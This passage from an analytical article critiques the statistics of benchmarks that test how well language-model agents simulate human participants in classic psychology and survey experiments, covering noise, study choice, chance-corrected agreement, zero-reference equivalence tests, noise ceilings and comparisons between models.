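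If these are simply two runs, the gap is about 3.5 times its expected standard error for the backstory agent and nearly 8 times for the agent without instructions. Together, the four pairs suggest a run-to-run standard deviation of about 0.02. With so few pairs this estimate is rough, but it is more than twice the reported errors for the same agents.

Mistral Small Creative's total also went up and down as temperature rose. With a demographic profile, it scored 0.382, 0.299, 0.394, 0.305 and 0.393 at temperatures of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. There is no obvious reason for temperature to have this effect. More likely, one or two results were close to a threshold and fell on different sides of it in different runs. Most of the movement is in the social studies, whose average switches between about 0.45 and 0.27. That average covers four studies, so a change of 0.7 in one of them would be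 enough to cause the switch.

The third source is the wording of the agent's instructions. Liu and colleagues wrote two more versions of the demographic prompt with the same information and tried all three with two models on two studies. The gap between the best and worst wording was 1.9 to 8.8 percentage points, which they call negligible next to differences of more than 32 points between agent designs. It is unclear which two studies they used. The study numbers are those of anchoring and the trust game, but the sample sizes match neither, and one of them, 468, is that of the drinking study.

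The effect of prompt wording on the total may well be small. The four gaps correspond to a standard deviation of very roughly 0.03 per study. If the effect varied independently between studies, it would mostly cancel out and leave an error of about 0.01 in the total. But every study uses the same prompt, so a wording that makes the model more cautious, for example, could push many scores the same way, and the error could stay near 0.03.

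The largest source is the choice of studies. The second paper's leaderboard makes a rough estimate possible, because it gives each agent's average for cognition, strategy and social psychology. Across the 40 agents, those three averages typically differ from each other with a standard deviation of about 0.14. Dividing by √3 gives a standard error of 0.08 for the total. Part of the spread comes from real differences between the fields, so the figure would be somewhat lower for someone who wanted exactly this mix of fields. It still dwarfs the other errors:

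| Source of error | Approximate standard error of a total |
|---|---|
| Which answers one run produced | 0.0003 to 0.015 |
| Running the whole simulation again | 0.02 |
| Wording of the agent's instructions | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Choice of 12 studies | 0.08 |

An average agent in the second paper scores 0.46, but it could plausibly score between 0.30 and 0.62 on a dozen other studies of the same general kind.

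Comparisons between agents are more reliable than this suggests, because all agents are tested on the same studies and a hard study lowers every agent's score. But agents also fail on different studies, so the error doesn't cancel completely. In the second paper, Liu and colleagues account for this when comparing agent designs by resampling whole studies as well as answers to get their margins of error. The leaderboard has no such margins.

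Significance tests across models don't show whether a difference would hold in other studies. The later version of the first paper reports that agents do better on social studies than on strategic ones with p < 10⁻⁹. The p-value is so small because the test used 40 agents, but those agents took only four studies of each kind. If scores vary between studies with a standard deviation of 0.27, the difference between two averages of four studies has a standard error of about 0.19, which is larger than the observed difference of 0.12. The test shows that agents like these do better on these four social studies than on these four strategic ones, but it can't show much about social and strategic experiments in general.

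### What happened when one study changed

The paper's revisions provide an accidental test of how much the choice of studies matters. The February version included Michael Billig and Henri Tajfel's 1973 study of group categorization. The later version replaced it with Gagnon and Bourhis's coin-toss experiment, and also replaced Mistral Small Creative with Gemma 4 26b. It kept the other eleven studies and nine models.

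For the 36 agents that appear in both versions, the change in total ranged from −0.017 to +0.069, with an average rise of 0.030. Replacing one study out of twelve can move a total by at most 1/12, or 0.083, so the swap could account for all of these changes. It was also enough to erase GPT-5 Nano's clear lead over Claude Haiku 4.5 with role-play instructions. GPT-5 Nano led by 0.377 to 0.293 in February, but Claude led by 0.363 to 0.360 in the later version.

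The table compares averages over all 40 agents in each version. Besides changing one study, the second paper uses ordinary averages and scores only findings with follow-up support, so its higher scores don't mean the agents improved.

| | February version | Later version | Second paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total | 0.362 | 0.397 | 0.462 |
| Social minus cognition | −0.02 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
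| Social minus strategy | +0.02 | +0.12 | +0.18 |
| Role-play minus no instructions | −0.017 | −0.009 | −0.017 |
| Demographic profile minus no instructions | +0.054 | +0.033 | +0.017 |

Between the first two versions, the averages for cognition and strategy hardly changed, while the social average rose by 0.10, as one would expect from replacing a hard social study with an easier one. That change put social psychology ahead of cognition and produced most of the gap between social and strategic studies that the later version reports with p < 10⁻⁹.

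In February, Liu and colleagues reported that models such as Claude Haiku and Mistral Small Creative scored significantly lower when told to act as a human participant. They suspected a "rationality bias", in which models overestimate how rational people are. In the later version, they tested for a general drop in scores from role-play, found none (p = .46), and wrote that the pattern was limited to models such as Claude Haiku and Grok.

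Much of the change came from removing Mistral Small Creative, whose score had fallen from 0.259 to 0.127 with role-play instructions. Without that model, the average drop in February was only 0.004. Claude Haiku no longer fits the description, since in the later version it scores 0.363 with the instructions and 0.362 without them. GPT OSS 20b has the biggest drop in that version, from 0.464 to 0.379.

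In the second paper, the average drop is again 0.017, and eight of the ten models do worse with role-play. But the role-play instructions raise the score by more than 0.02 on 15 findings and lower it by more than 0.02 on another 15. Role-play may lower scores slightly in general, but twelve studies aren't enough to establish that.

Liu and colleagues reversed a third conclusion, about a mixture that draws each answer from one of the ten models at random. In February, they reported that it did worse than almost any single model, with a total of about 0.26. That total doesn't match the mixture's field averages. For its fourth version, these were 0.72, 0.33 and 0.31, which average 0.45, but the printed total is 0.262. The single models' totals do match the averages of their three fields. In the later version, the mixture still scored below the typical model (0.327 against 0.397), but in their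 second paper they find that it agrees with people at least as well as most single models do.

A demographic profile has helped in all three versions, though the benefit has shrunk by about two thirds. Most of the other results have changed sign between versions.

### Profiles instead of a total

A total score depends heavily on which studies it includes, so one option is to replace it with a profile that lists what the agent did on each finding. The second paper reports results for separate fields and findings, but it still ranks agents by their totals.

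The strongest argument for profiles is that few individual results are close to the average. In the second paper, 25% of test scores are above 0.9 and 31% are below 0.1. A total of 0.46 therefore mostly reflects an agent getting some effects clearly right and missing others altogether, rather than being about half right on everything. A user needs to know which effects the agent gets right.

Two agents can also reach nearly the same total in different ways. Gemini 3 Flash scores 0.475 with role-play instructions and 0.476 with a backstory. With role-play, its averages are 0.51 for cognition, 0.47 for strategy and 0.44 for social psychology. With a backstory, they are 0.67, 0.20 and 0.56. The two are nearly tied on the leaderboard, but the backstory is probably a poor choice for simulating a negotiation because its strategy score is so low.

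A useful profile would give the direction and size of each effect next to the human result. For three of the classics, the typical results look like this:

| Effect | People | Simulated participants | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm seems more intentional than help | 82% against 23% | 95.7% against 0% | Right direction, exaggerated |
| Students think others are more comfortable with drinking | Gap of 1.71 points | Gap of 0.63 points | Right direction, too small |
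| Gains favour the sure option, losses the risky one | Choices reverse | Often the sure option both times | Missing |

Averaging the first two rows could make the agents' effect sizes look about right, even though one is too large and the other too small.

A profile should also include the agent's refusal rate. In the February version, refusals made up 4.8% of responses when the model had no instructions and 0.3% when it had a backstory. If refusals are more common in some conditions than in others, a difference between those conditions may partly reflect which answers are missing.

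Profiles have drawbacks. A table of 45 findings for each of 40 agents has 1,800 entries, and someone advertising a model can pick out a few flattering ones. Single entries are also noisier than totals, so each would need several complete runs of the simulation. Finally, a developer will want some kind of average to judge whether a new version of an agent is better overall.

A total is best suited to that last use, provided the studies, the scoring rule and the number of simulated participants all stay fixed. The rows for the most similar findings are more informative for deciding whether to trust a simulation of a particular experiment, and a high total is a poor substitute if there are no such rows.

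## Baselines and ceilings for reading a score

In the later version of the first HumanStudy-Bench paper, the average agent had a PAS of 0.40. The scale runs from 0 to 1, but 0.5 is not chance level, so this score does not by itself show that the average agent did worse than chance. To interpret it, one has to know what an agent would score if it ignored the experiments and what a new group of people would score if they took part in them.

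When a test has strong human evidence, its score almost equals the probability that the agent shows the effect too. Liu and colleagues chose studies with strong effects, so an agent's PAS is roughly the average of those probabilities. An agent that clearly doesn't react scores close to 0, not 0.5.

### Four imaginary agents

Suppose every test compares two groups of 50 participants on a yes-or-no question, and people always show either an overwhelming effect or exactly no difference. The table gives the average three-way score of four imaginary agents on two suites, one in which every effect is real and one in which half of the human results are null.

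| Agent | All effects real | Half null |
|---|---|---|
| Never reacts | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Always shows the expected effect, hugely | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Tosses a coin between those two behaviours | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Copies the human result perfectly | 1.00 | 0.92 |

If every effect is real, the agent that always shows a huge effect gets the same score as the perfect copy. Adding null findings separates their scores and brings the scores of the three agents that have no information about people within 0.08 of each other.

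The coin-tossing agent's 0.52 isn't a fair chance level either, because that agent never guesses the wrong direction for an effect. If it chose at random between the expected effect, the opposite effect and no effect, it would average 0.35 on the suite of real effects. The average real agent scores 0.40, which is between these two scores.

An agent that never reacts to the manipulations is a clearer reference point. Its answers would still fluctuate by chance, which would raise its average PAS to about 0.09 in a study with 78 participants, like Knobe's. A PAS of 0.40 could therefore come from an agent that clearly reproduces about a third of the effects and doesn't react to the other manipulations.

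HumanStudy-Bench has few nulls, so it is much closer to the suite of real effects. Its low scores are more informative than its high ones because an agent could get a high score, but not a low one, by overreacting in the expected direction. Overreaction is a realistic worry, since the models in Cui and colleagues' replication often produced effects that the original studies had not found.

### Correcting for chance

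Researchers who compare two doctors' diagnoses face a similar problem. If both doctors diagnose a rare illness in 5% of patients at random, they will agree on about 90% of patients. The usual remedy is a chance-corrected coefficient, and the best known is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater kept their overall rate of "yes" but assigned verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

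Kappa can be applied to a benchmark by treating the human study and the agent as two raters who each say whether an effect is significant. Suppose people show an effect in 50 of 100 tests, the agent shows one in 60, and they agree on 70. The agreement expected by chance is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

Suppose people show an effect in all 100 tests and the agent in 70. Observed agreement is 0.7, but expected agreement is also 0.7, so kappa is 0. Kappa is 0 for any agent that misses at least one effect, and undefined for an agent that misses none, because the formula then divides zero by zero.

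Cohen's kappa can be low even when agreement is high, a problem statisticians call the kappa paradox. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) gives an example from interviews for personality disorders. Two clinicians saw the same ten patients. One diagnosed dependent personality disorder in one patient and the other diagnosed it in none, so they agreed on nine of the ten, but kappa was 0.

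Kilem Gwet, one of that paper's authors, proposed a coefficient called AC1 to avoid this. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term, 2q(1 − q), where q is the two raters' average rate of "yes". This term can't exceed 0.5 and is small when nearly all verdicts are the same. For the ten patients, q is 0.05, the chance term is 0.095 and AC1 is 0.89.

Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, found an equally large gap between kappa (0.04) and AC1 (0.88) when three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether they had randomised individuals or communities. The paper gives the observed agreement as 84%, but AC1 can't be higher than observed agreement. The 84% seems to be the share of trials on which all three evaluators agreed, while any two of them agreed about 89% of the time. Zec and colleagues suggest that AC1 may always be appropriate.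 But according to *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), Vach and Gerke object that AC1 rests on a different model from kappa and so measures something else.

For a benchmark, the choice matters a great deal. The next table scores the same four imaginary agents on their yes-or-no verdicts:

| Agent | Kappa, all real | AC1, all real | Kappa, half null | AC1, half null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reacts | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.2 |
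| Always shows the effect | Undefined | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect copy | Undefined | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On the suite of real effects, AC1 still gives a perfect score to an agent that always shows an effect. Kappa is uninformative there, which is arguably correct, since results on such a suite can't distinguish that agent from one that understands people. Changing the formula can't make up for the lack of null findings in the suite.

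PAS has no chance correction. Liu and colleagues cite Gwet's handbook for the idea of a probability of agreement, but their score corresponds only to p_o. One reason is that PAS scores each test separately, whereas kappa and AC1 need the rates of "yes" across a whole set of tests. A fixed baseline of 0.5 would work on single tests and would turn a score A into 2A − 1. The original paper's averaging method also calculates 2A − 1, but only as an intermediate step. However, a baseline of 0.5 would be hard to justify when nearly all the tested effects are real, since an agent that never reacts scores far below it.

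### A simulation that always reports zero

An agent that never reacts scores badly on classic experiments because their effects are large, but it can score surprisingly well on collections of smaller effects. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) study this problem in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* using a "zero reference", an imaginary simulation that always reports an effect of exactly zero.

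An ordinary significance test can fail to find a difference between simulated and human effects just because the samples are small, so a non-significant difference doesn't show that the effects match. An equivalence test requires evidence that they are close. The researcher chooses a margin δ in advance, such as 0.20 standard deviations, and calculates the simulation's error, which is the simulated effect minus the human effect. The simulation passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for that error lies between −δ and δ.

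The zero reference has an error as well, which is the human effect with its sign reversed. If people show an effect b with standard error SE, the zero reference passes when

|b| + 1.645 × SE < δ.

Shao and colleagues call the left-hand side the zero-reference threshold. It does not depend on the simulation, so researchers can calculate it before running a model. If the threshold is below the margin, a simulation that ignores the treatment and reports zero will pass.

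Useful margins also have a lower limit, the precision floor, which is 1.645 × SE. If a simulation is independent of the human sample, its error can't be known more precisely than the human effect, so no such simulation can pass with a margin below the floor. With two equal groups, getting the floor below 0.20 standard deviations requires about 136 people per group, and getting it below 0.10 requires about 540.

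Knobe's experiment shows how demanding this is. Its d of 1.50 has a standard error of about 0.26, so the floor is 0.42 and the zero-reference threshold is 1.92. With 78 participants, the experiment is too small to show that even a perfect model matches the effect to within 0.20. A margin of 0.5 would be wide enough, and the zero reference would still fail badly.

### When a pass shows a response

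Shao and colleagues say that a simulation separates from the zero reference if it passes the equivalence test and the zero reference fails. For this to happen, the equivalence margin must lie between the precision floor and the zero-reference threshold. If both pass, the result shows agreement within the margin, but not that the simulation responded to the treatment.

Separation can also happen by luck. In one example from Shao and colleagues, the margin is 0.20, the human effect is 0.118 and its standard error is 0.05. The zero-reference threshold is just over 0.20, so the zero reference narrowly fails. A simulation with no true response would pass 43% of the time, because it needs only a tiny random error in the right direction. With a margin of 0.185, it would pass only 5% of the time. Shao and colleagues therefore recommend calculating this probability in advance and fixing the margin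 before looking at the results.

Even an accurate simulation can fail to separate from the zero reference. In another of their calculations, a simulation with exactly the right effect almost always passes the equivalence test. But if the human effect is only half the margin, the zero reference almost always passes too, so the simulation separates less than 5% of the time. If the human effect equals the margin, the simulation separates 95% of the time.

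### GPT-4 against zero on 156 contrasts

Shao and colleagues applied the check to GPT-4 predictions that another team had published for 70 American survey experiments. They used that team's 156 hypothesised contrasts, each between two conditions, and a margin of 0.20 standard deviations.

| | GPT-4 passes | GPT-4 fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reference passes | 42 | 30 | 72 |
| Zero reference fails | 16 | 68 | 84 |
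| Total | 58 | 98 | 156 |

GPT-4 passed fewer contrasts than a simulation that always reports zero, which passes 72. It also passed no more than the 61.4 expected from a simulation with no true response but as much random noise as GPT-4's predictions. The noisy simulation passes fewer than the one that always reports zero because noise makes it harder for the confidence interval to fit inside the margin.

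GPT-4 passed 16 contrasts that the zero reference failed. The noisy simulation with no response would produce only 1.58 of these on average, so GPT-4's predictions clearly contained information about how people respond. They also correlated with the human effects at 0.81.

The scale of GPT-4's predictions seems to explain both results. Squared errors in the raw predictions were only 10% lower than those of the zero reference. After Shao and colleagues rescaled each study's predictions by a factor estimated from the other studies, the reduction was 66%, and the number of passes rose from 58 to 76. GPT-4 ranked effects by size fairly well but estimated their sizes poorly. Even after rescaling, 54 of the 76 passes were on contrasts that the zero reference also passed.

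Agreement on significance has the same weakness. People showed no significant effect in 93 of the 156 contrasts, so the zero reference matches the human result on those 93 (60%). GPT-4 matched it on 91 or 110, depending on how Shao and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in its predictions. Always predicting a significant effect would match only 63.

HumanStudy-Bench is nearly the reverse, since always finding an effect would score close to 1 and never finding one would score close to 0. A match rate of 60% or a PAS of 0.60 therefore means little unless you know how often people showed an effect in the collection of studies being scored.

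Shao and colleagues' reanalysis was exploratory, and they chose its margin after the fact, but the main result seems robust. Across their alternative versions of the analysis, GPT-4 separated on 10 to 22 contrasts, while a simulation with no response would be expected to separate on 1.0 to 1.8. They also show why the margin needs to be fixed in advance. If a researcher could pick a different margin for each contrast after seeing the predictions, a simulation with no response would be expected to separate at some margin on 48.9 contrasts, compared with 63 for GPT-4.

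### Claude Sonnet 5.5 and a message about climate norms

The same paper includes a preregistered audit of Claude Sonnet 5.5 on two experiments about climate change. Andre and colleagues studied 4,003 Americans. The treatment group read that 79% of Americans think people should try to fight global warming, and the researchers then measured willingness to express support for climate action publicly. Geiger and colleagues studied 3,361 people in 11 countries who believed in climate change. The treatment group read how common that belief was in their country, and the researchers measured intention to discuss climate change.

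Shao and colleagues gave Sonnet a persona for each respondent, based on that person's answers before the treatment. Sonnet answered as each persona with and without the message, in separate sessions. For each experiment, the researchers compared the message's average effect on intentions and its gradient with the human results, using a margin of 0.10 standard deviations. The gradient measures how the effect changes with the error in a person's earlier guess about other people's views.

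| Effect on intentions | People | Sonnet 5.5 | Sonnet passes | Zero-reference threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andre, average | 0.007 | 0.028 | Yes | 0.053 |
| Andre, gradient | −0.016 | −0.002 | Yes | 0.061 |
| Geiger, average | 0.031 | 0.040 | Yes | 0.080 |
| Geiger, gradient | 0.036 | −0.032 | No | 0.085 |

Sonnet passed three of the four tests. All four thresholds are below 0.10, so the zero reference passed every test. Two smaller models, Qwen and Gemma, simulated a slightly negative average effect in the Andre experiment and also passed that test. The human effects on intentions were too close to zero for these tests to show whether a model had reacted to the message.

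Shao and colleagues registered another check that the zero reference could not pass. People who had underestimated support for climate action by more should revise their beliefs about it by more, which gives a negative gradient for beliefs. Sonnet reproduced this gradient well. In the Andre experiment it was −0.162 for Sonnet and −0.182 for people, and in the Geiger experiment it was −0.096 for Sonnet and −0.081 for people.

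But in the Andre experiment, the message raised people's estimates of what others think and do by 0.351 standard deviations overall, and Sonnet's by only 0.065, less than a fifth as much. The personas had the same earlier beliefs as the real respondents, and the two gradients are nearly equal. If the relationship is roughly linear, the shortfall must therefore be about the same size whether a respondent's earlier guess was accurate or far off.

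This also casts doubt on the match between Sonnet's intentions and people's. The message clearly changed people's beliefs but not their intentions. Sonnet showed a similar near-zero effect on intentions, but its beliefs had barely changed either. A researcher who used Sonnet to test a message that does change people's intentions might wrongly conclude that the message had failed.

Shao and colleagues planned the tests on intentions and the belief gradient in advance, but not the zero-reference check. They also chose to emphasise the average belief change after looking at the results, so some selection is possible. However, all five models that answered the belief questions showed a smaller change than people did, with effects from −0.075 to 0.197.

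A ceiling also limited the paper's second, exploratory study. Groups of five people discussed a problem in which each member knew facts that the others lacked, and adding an AI facilitator brought out 2.9 more of the 30 facts on average. When Sonnet played all five members, groups without a facilitator already mentioned 27.24 facts. That left room for an increase of only 2.76, so the simulation couldn't have matched the human effect even with a perfect facilitator. The actual increase was 1.02.

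### How well could a perfect simulation score?

An ECS of 0 is a natural baseline for effect sizes, since an agent that shows the same effect in every experiment gets that score. The highest achievable score is harder to determine because the published effects contain sampling error that no simulation could predict.

Liu and colleagues estimated this noise ceiling by simulation:

1. Take the 43 findings for which they could calculate Cohen's d.
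2. Give each published d a standard error of √(4/n + d²/(2n)), where n is the number of people in the original study.
3. Draw two new values for each finding from a bell curve with that standard error, centred on the published d.
4. Calculate the ECS between the two sets of values, and repeat everything 1,000 times.

The ceiling averaged 0.928, with a correlation of 0.932 and a scale factor of 0.996. The best agent scored 0.265, about 29% of that ceiling, so sampling error alone can't explain the low scores.

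The ceiling is the expected score of a new human sample of the same size, because both sets of values contain noise. Liu and colleagues describe it as the score of an ideal replicator that matches the population effect exactly, but a replicator like that, with no noise of its own, would score slightly higher, roughly 0.96.

A more serious problem is that the simulation treats the published effects as correct on average, while later studies of the classics usually found smaller ones. The original framing effect was 1.05 with 307 students, which gives a standard error of about 0.12. One follow-up found 0.31, six standard errors lower. The simulated replicators would almost never differ that much from the original.

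Real replications agree with the original studies much less than simulated ones do. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.43 between original and replicated effect sizes. The highest correlation for any agent in HumanStudy-Bench is 0.31, which is much closer to 0.43 than to the 0.932 from simulated replications. But 0.43 is probably too low a ceiling for the agents, because Tyner and colleagues didn't restrict their sample to effects that later research had confirmed. For the classic studies, the correlation between old and new human results is likely between 0.43 and 0.932.

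Smaller effects also lower the scale factor, as in the earlier example where halving every effect cut ECS to 0.44. If people today show effects about half as large as the original participants did, a faithful simulation of people today could score far below 0.928.

### Differences between populations and designs

The noise ceiling also doesn't account for real differences between groups of people. Knobe's effect had a d of about 1.5 in New York and 2.6 in Germany, a gap of four standard errors for a sample of Knobe's size. An agent that perfectly simulated Germans would therefore lose points if it were scored against the New York result.

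Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, measured how large such differences usually are. They reanalysed projects in which many teams ran the same experiment on different populations and estimated the standard deviation of the true effects after removing sampling error. Among the 46 effects measured in Cohen's d, the median standard deviation was only 0.06, but the largest was 0.69.

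Differences between experimental designs were larger. When researchers tested the same hypothesis on the same population with different designs, the median standard deviation was 0.23, though this comes from just 11 estimates from two papers. HumanStudy-Bench keeps the original wording where possible, which should avoid much of this variation, but turning a coin toss or a payment into text also changes the design.

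A rough calculation suggests that differences between populations and designs wouldn't close the gap between the best agent and the ceiling. If a typical finding has a standard error of 0.2, a ceiling of 0.928 implies that the human effects have a standard deviation of about 0.7. Adding the median difference between populations lowers the ceiling only to 0.92. Adding the median difference between designs as well lowers it to about 0.84, and the best agent would still score less than a third of that. Effects have generally shrunk since the original studies, which probably matters more.

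A better ceiling would come from follow-up studies of real people. Liu and colleagues list three for each classic study. Where a follow-up tested the same contrasts as the original, its effect sizes could be scored against the original's as if the follow-up were an agent. That score would reflect sampling error, shrinkage and differences between populations.

For PAS, Liu and colleagues put the ceiling close to 1, because the human evidence for the chosen effects is so strong that a repeat of the study should also find strong evidence. This again assumes the published effect sizes are correct, but two of the three follow-ups on bargaining found a d of about 0.4, compared with 1.58 in the original. If 0.4 is right, a perfect simulation with 45 participants per condition would often produce ambiguous data, and its score on that test would be around 0.5.

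## Comparing models and agent designs

In the later version of their first paper, Liu and colleagues gave ten language models four sets of instructions each, making 40 agents. The average PAS was 0.397. Gemini 3 Flash with a demographic profile scored highest, at 0.531, and Grok 4.1 Fast with role-play instructions scored lowest, at 0.289.

### Ten models, four designs

The four designs tell the model more and more about whom to play:

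- Blank: two lines tell the model to follow the experimenter's instructions and be concise.
- Role-play: one more sentence says that the model is taking part in a psychology experiment as a human participant.
- Demographic profile: the model also gets an age, a gender and an education that fit the original sample, such as a 21-year-old female college student.
- Backstory: the model gets a short biography, which another model wrote. One example describes a landscape architect with two teenage daughters who plays golf with his brother on Sundays.

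Liu and colleagues write that only the participant's identity differs between designs. This isn't quite true of the backstory, because its prompt also says that answers should reflect the character's background. Any difference between the profile and backstory results could come from that added instruction.

The table gives average PAS by field. The rows for the random mixture of models and for Gemma average over the four designs.

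| Agents | Cognition | Strategy | Social | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten models, blank | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Ten models, role-play | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Ten models, demographic profile | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Ten models, backstory | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Mixture of the ten models | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 4 26b, temperature 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
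| Gemma 4 26b, temperature 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 4 26b, temperature 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 4 26b, temperature 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 4 26b, temperature 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

Profiles and backstories have almost the same total score, and Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between them (p = .82). But compared with a profile, a backstory raised the cognition score of nine of the ten models and lowered the strategy score of nine. Someone simulating a bargaining game should probably leave the backstory out, although each field has only four studies, so one or two of them could be responsible for these differences.

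Judging by Liu and colleagues' totals, the choice of model seems to matter more than the instructions, although they write that the largest swings come from changing the instructions. Differences between models account for about 60% of the variation among the 40 totals, and differences between designs for about 16%. The remaining 24% comes from particular pairings of model and design and from noise. For example, a demographic profile raised Gemini 3 Flash's total by 0.116 over the blank design but lowered GPT OSS 20b's by 0.048.

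The mixture does badly mainly on cognition. Liu and colleagues attribute its low total to mixing models, which they say adds noise within each condition but no difference between conditions. That should lower its score in every area, but it beats the average single model on strategy. With blank instructions it scored 0.01 on cognition, lower than an agent that never reacts would usually get. This version of the benchmark averages log-odds within studies, so one extreme failure in a study may have pulled that study's whole score towards zero.

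No temperature was best in every field. Gemma's cognition score was lowest at 1.0, the setting used for the main results, in all four designs. Its strategy score was 0.11 to 0.20 lower at 0.7 than at 0.5 in every design, then recovered at 1.0. Chance is unlikely to produce the same dip in four separate sets of runs, and there is no obvious reason why a temperature of 0.7 would lower the score when 1.0 does not. A fault in one study's runs at 0.7 would explain the dip.

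### The claim that size doesn't matter

Liu and colleagues conclude that larger models don't agree with people better. They compare "flagship" models with open ones, which anyone can download, using each model's best total from the four designs. The flagship models average 0.450 and the open ones 0.428 (p = .91).

The two averages match a split between the suite's four closed models and its six open ones, so the "flagships" are Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Nano and Grok 4.1 Fast. All four are small or fast versions within their families, and GPT-5 Nano is the smallest GPT-5 model, so the comparison has little to do with size.

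The p-value also looks wrong, since the same test on the leaderboard's best scores gives about .61. That is still far from significant, but a test of four models against six would detect only a very large difference. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.05 to 0.10, so the closed models could still have an advantage three times as large as the average benefit of a demographic profile.

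Taking each model at its best causes another problem, because it rewards models whose scores vary. Run-to-run variation alone, at the 0.02 estimated earlier, would raise the best of four equal scores by about 0.02. The choice of design even decides which group wins:

| Design | Four closed models | Six open models |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0.364 | 0.394 |
| Role-play | 0.353 | 0.387 |
| Demographic profile | 0.432 | 0.404 |
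| Backstory | 0.423 | 0.415 |
| Average of the four | 0.393 | 0.400 |
| Best of the four | 0.450 | 0.428 |

The suite contains only one pair of models that differ mainly in size, GPT OSS 20b and GPT OSS 120b, which have roughly 20 billion and 120 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training). The smaller model averages 0.418 and the larger one 0.380. This difference comes mostly from a large gap with blank instructions.

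Among the six open models, larger models tend to score lower. Mistral Nemo, with 12 billion parameters, averages 0.465, the highest of all ten models, and DeepSeek V3.2, with about 670 billion, averages 0.364. The rank correlation between size and score is −0.83. With six models, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The models also differ in age, training and design. Qwen3 Next 80b, for instance, uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, so it isn't clear whether it counts as large.

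### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of two agents pairs their scores study by study, since a hard study lowers both. The leaderboard gives only field averages, but these are enough for a rough example. With demographic profiles, Gemini 3 Flash has the highest total, followed by Mistral Nemo. Gemini scores 0.10 lower than Mistral Nemo on cognition, but 0.11 higher on strategy and 0.13 higher on social psychology. The average difference is about 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.07, so these studies can't show which agent is better.

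The researchers also have to settle on the designs before seeing the scores. They could give every model the same instructions, or use some of the studies to choose each model's instructions and score the model on the rest. The second method measures how well a model does after tuning, without counting lucky results from the tuning itself.

Comparing many agents also requires a correction for chance findings. Forty agents make 780 pairs, and if no two agents really differed, about 39 of them would still come out significant at the .05 level. The test of whether demographic profiles help has the same problem on a smaller scale. Nine of ten models improved with profiles, with an average gain of 0.033 and a p-value of .049, but this was one of eight tests in the paper's summary. A standard correction (Holm's) would raise the p-value to about .25. Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast,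 also account for about 60% of the gain.

### Tests with a wider range of models

Larger models score clearly higher on SimBench, which measures how well a model matches the share of people choosing each answer. In 2025, Hu and colleagues tested 45 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters and found that each tenfold increase in size added roughly the same number of points. The gain was less steady among the Qwen2.5 chat models, which scored −12.0 at 3 billion parameters, 23.8 at 32 billion and 27.6 at 72 billion. Their gain per tenfold increase fell from about 35 points between the first two sizes to about 11 between the last two.

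Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chat model, helped models with more than about 10 billion parameters but often hurt smaller ones. It also helped by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree, and it hurt where they split almost evenly. Hu and colleagues estimate that tuning adds about 6.5 points directly, probably because the model follows the task better, and subtracts about 1.7 by making its answers less varied. However, they asked tuned models to state percentages but read the untuned models' probabilities directly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning.

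More reasoning didn't help either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40.8 normally and 39.5 when it reasoned at length before answering.

The most controlled evidence on scale comes from Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, from July 2026. They used 85 models with the same architecture and the same source of training text, so the models differed mainly in size and in compute, the amount of calculation that went into training. The models predicted people's answers in three settings:

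- the World Values Survey, which covers opinions in many countries
- Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments in which people make repeated choices
- a US survey that has followed the same people since 1986, where the task was to predict their answers in 2019

Predictions improved steadily with compute in all three datasets. Compute explained 97% of the variation between models in Psych-101, 88% in the US survey and 85% in the World Values Survey.

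Ziems and colleagues then tested 35 open models with up to 70 billion parameters, and the results were less consistent. General ability, measured with standard benchmarks, explained 60% of the variation in how well models predicted Canadians' opinions but only 6% for Pakistanis. The link was closer for places that web text mentions more often. Progress on the US survey also looks slow. The best model predicted 65% of the answers, and they estimate that another 5 percentage points would take over 1,000 times as much compute.

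Ziems and colleagues expect scale alone to bring little improvement on at least a third of the behavioural tasks. In one of these, people choose between options whose rewards are related, so learning about one option helps them predict the rewards of the others. The researchers also gave models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters extra training on such experiments. On four of the five hardest tasks, the larger models still did no better than the smaller ones.

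Some of the paper's forecasts are too optimistic. For Myanmar, where the best model's error was 0.48, it predicts an error near zero with 83 times as much compute. This forecast assumes the error falls in a straight line. Under the paper's scaling power law, that much compute would reduce the error only to about 0.16, and the error would never reach zero.

### CogGym's results by model family

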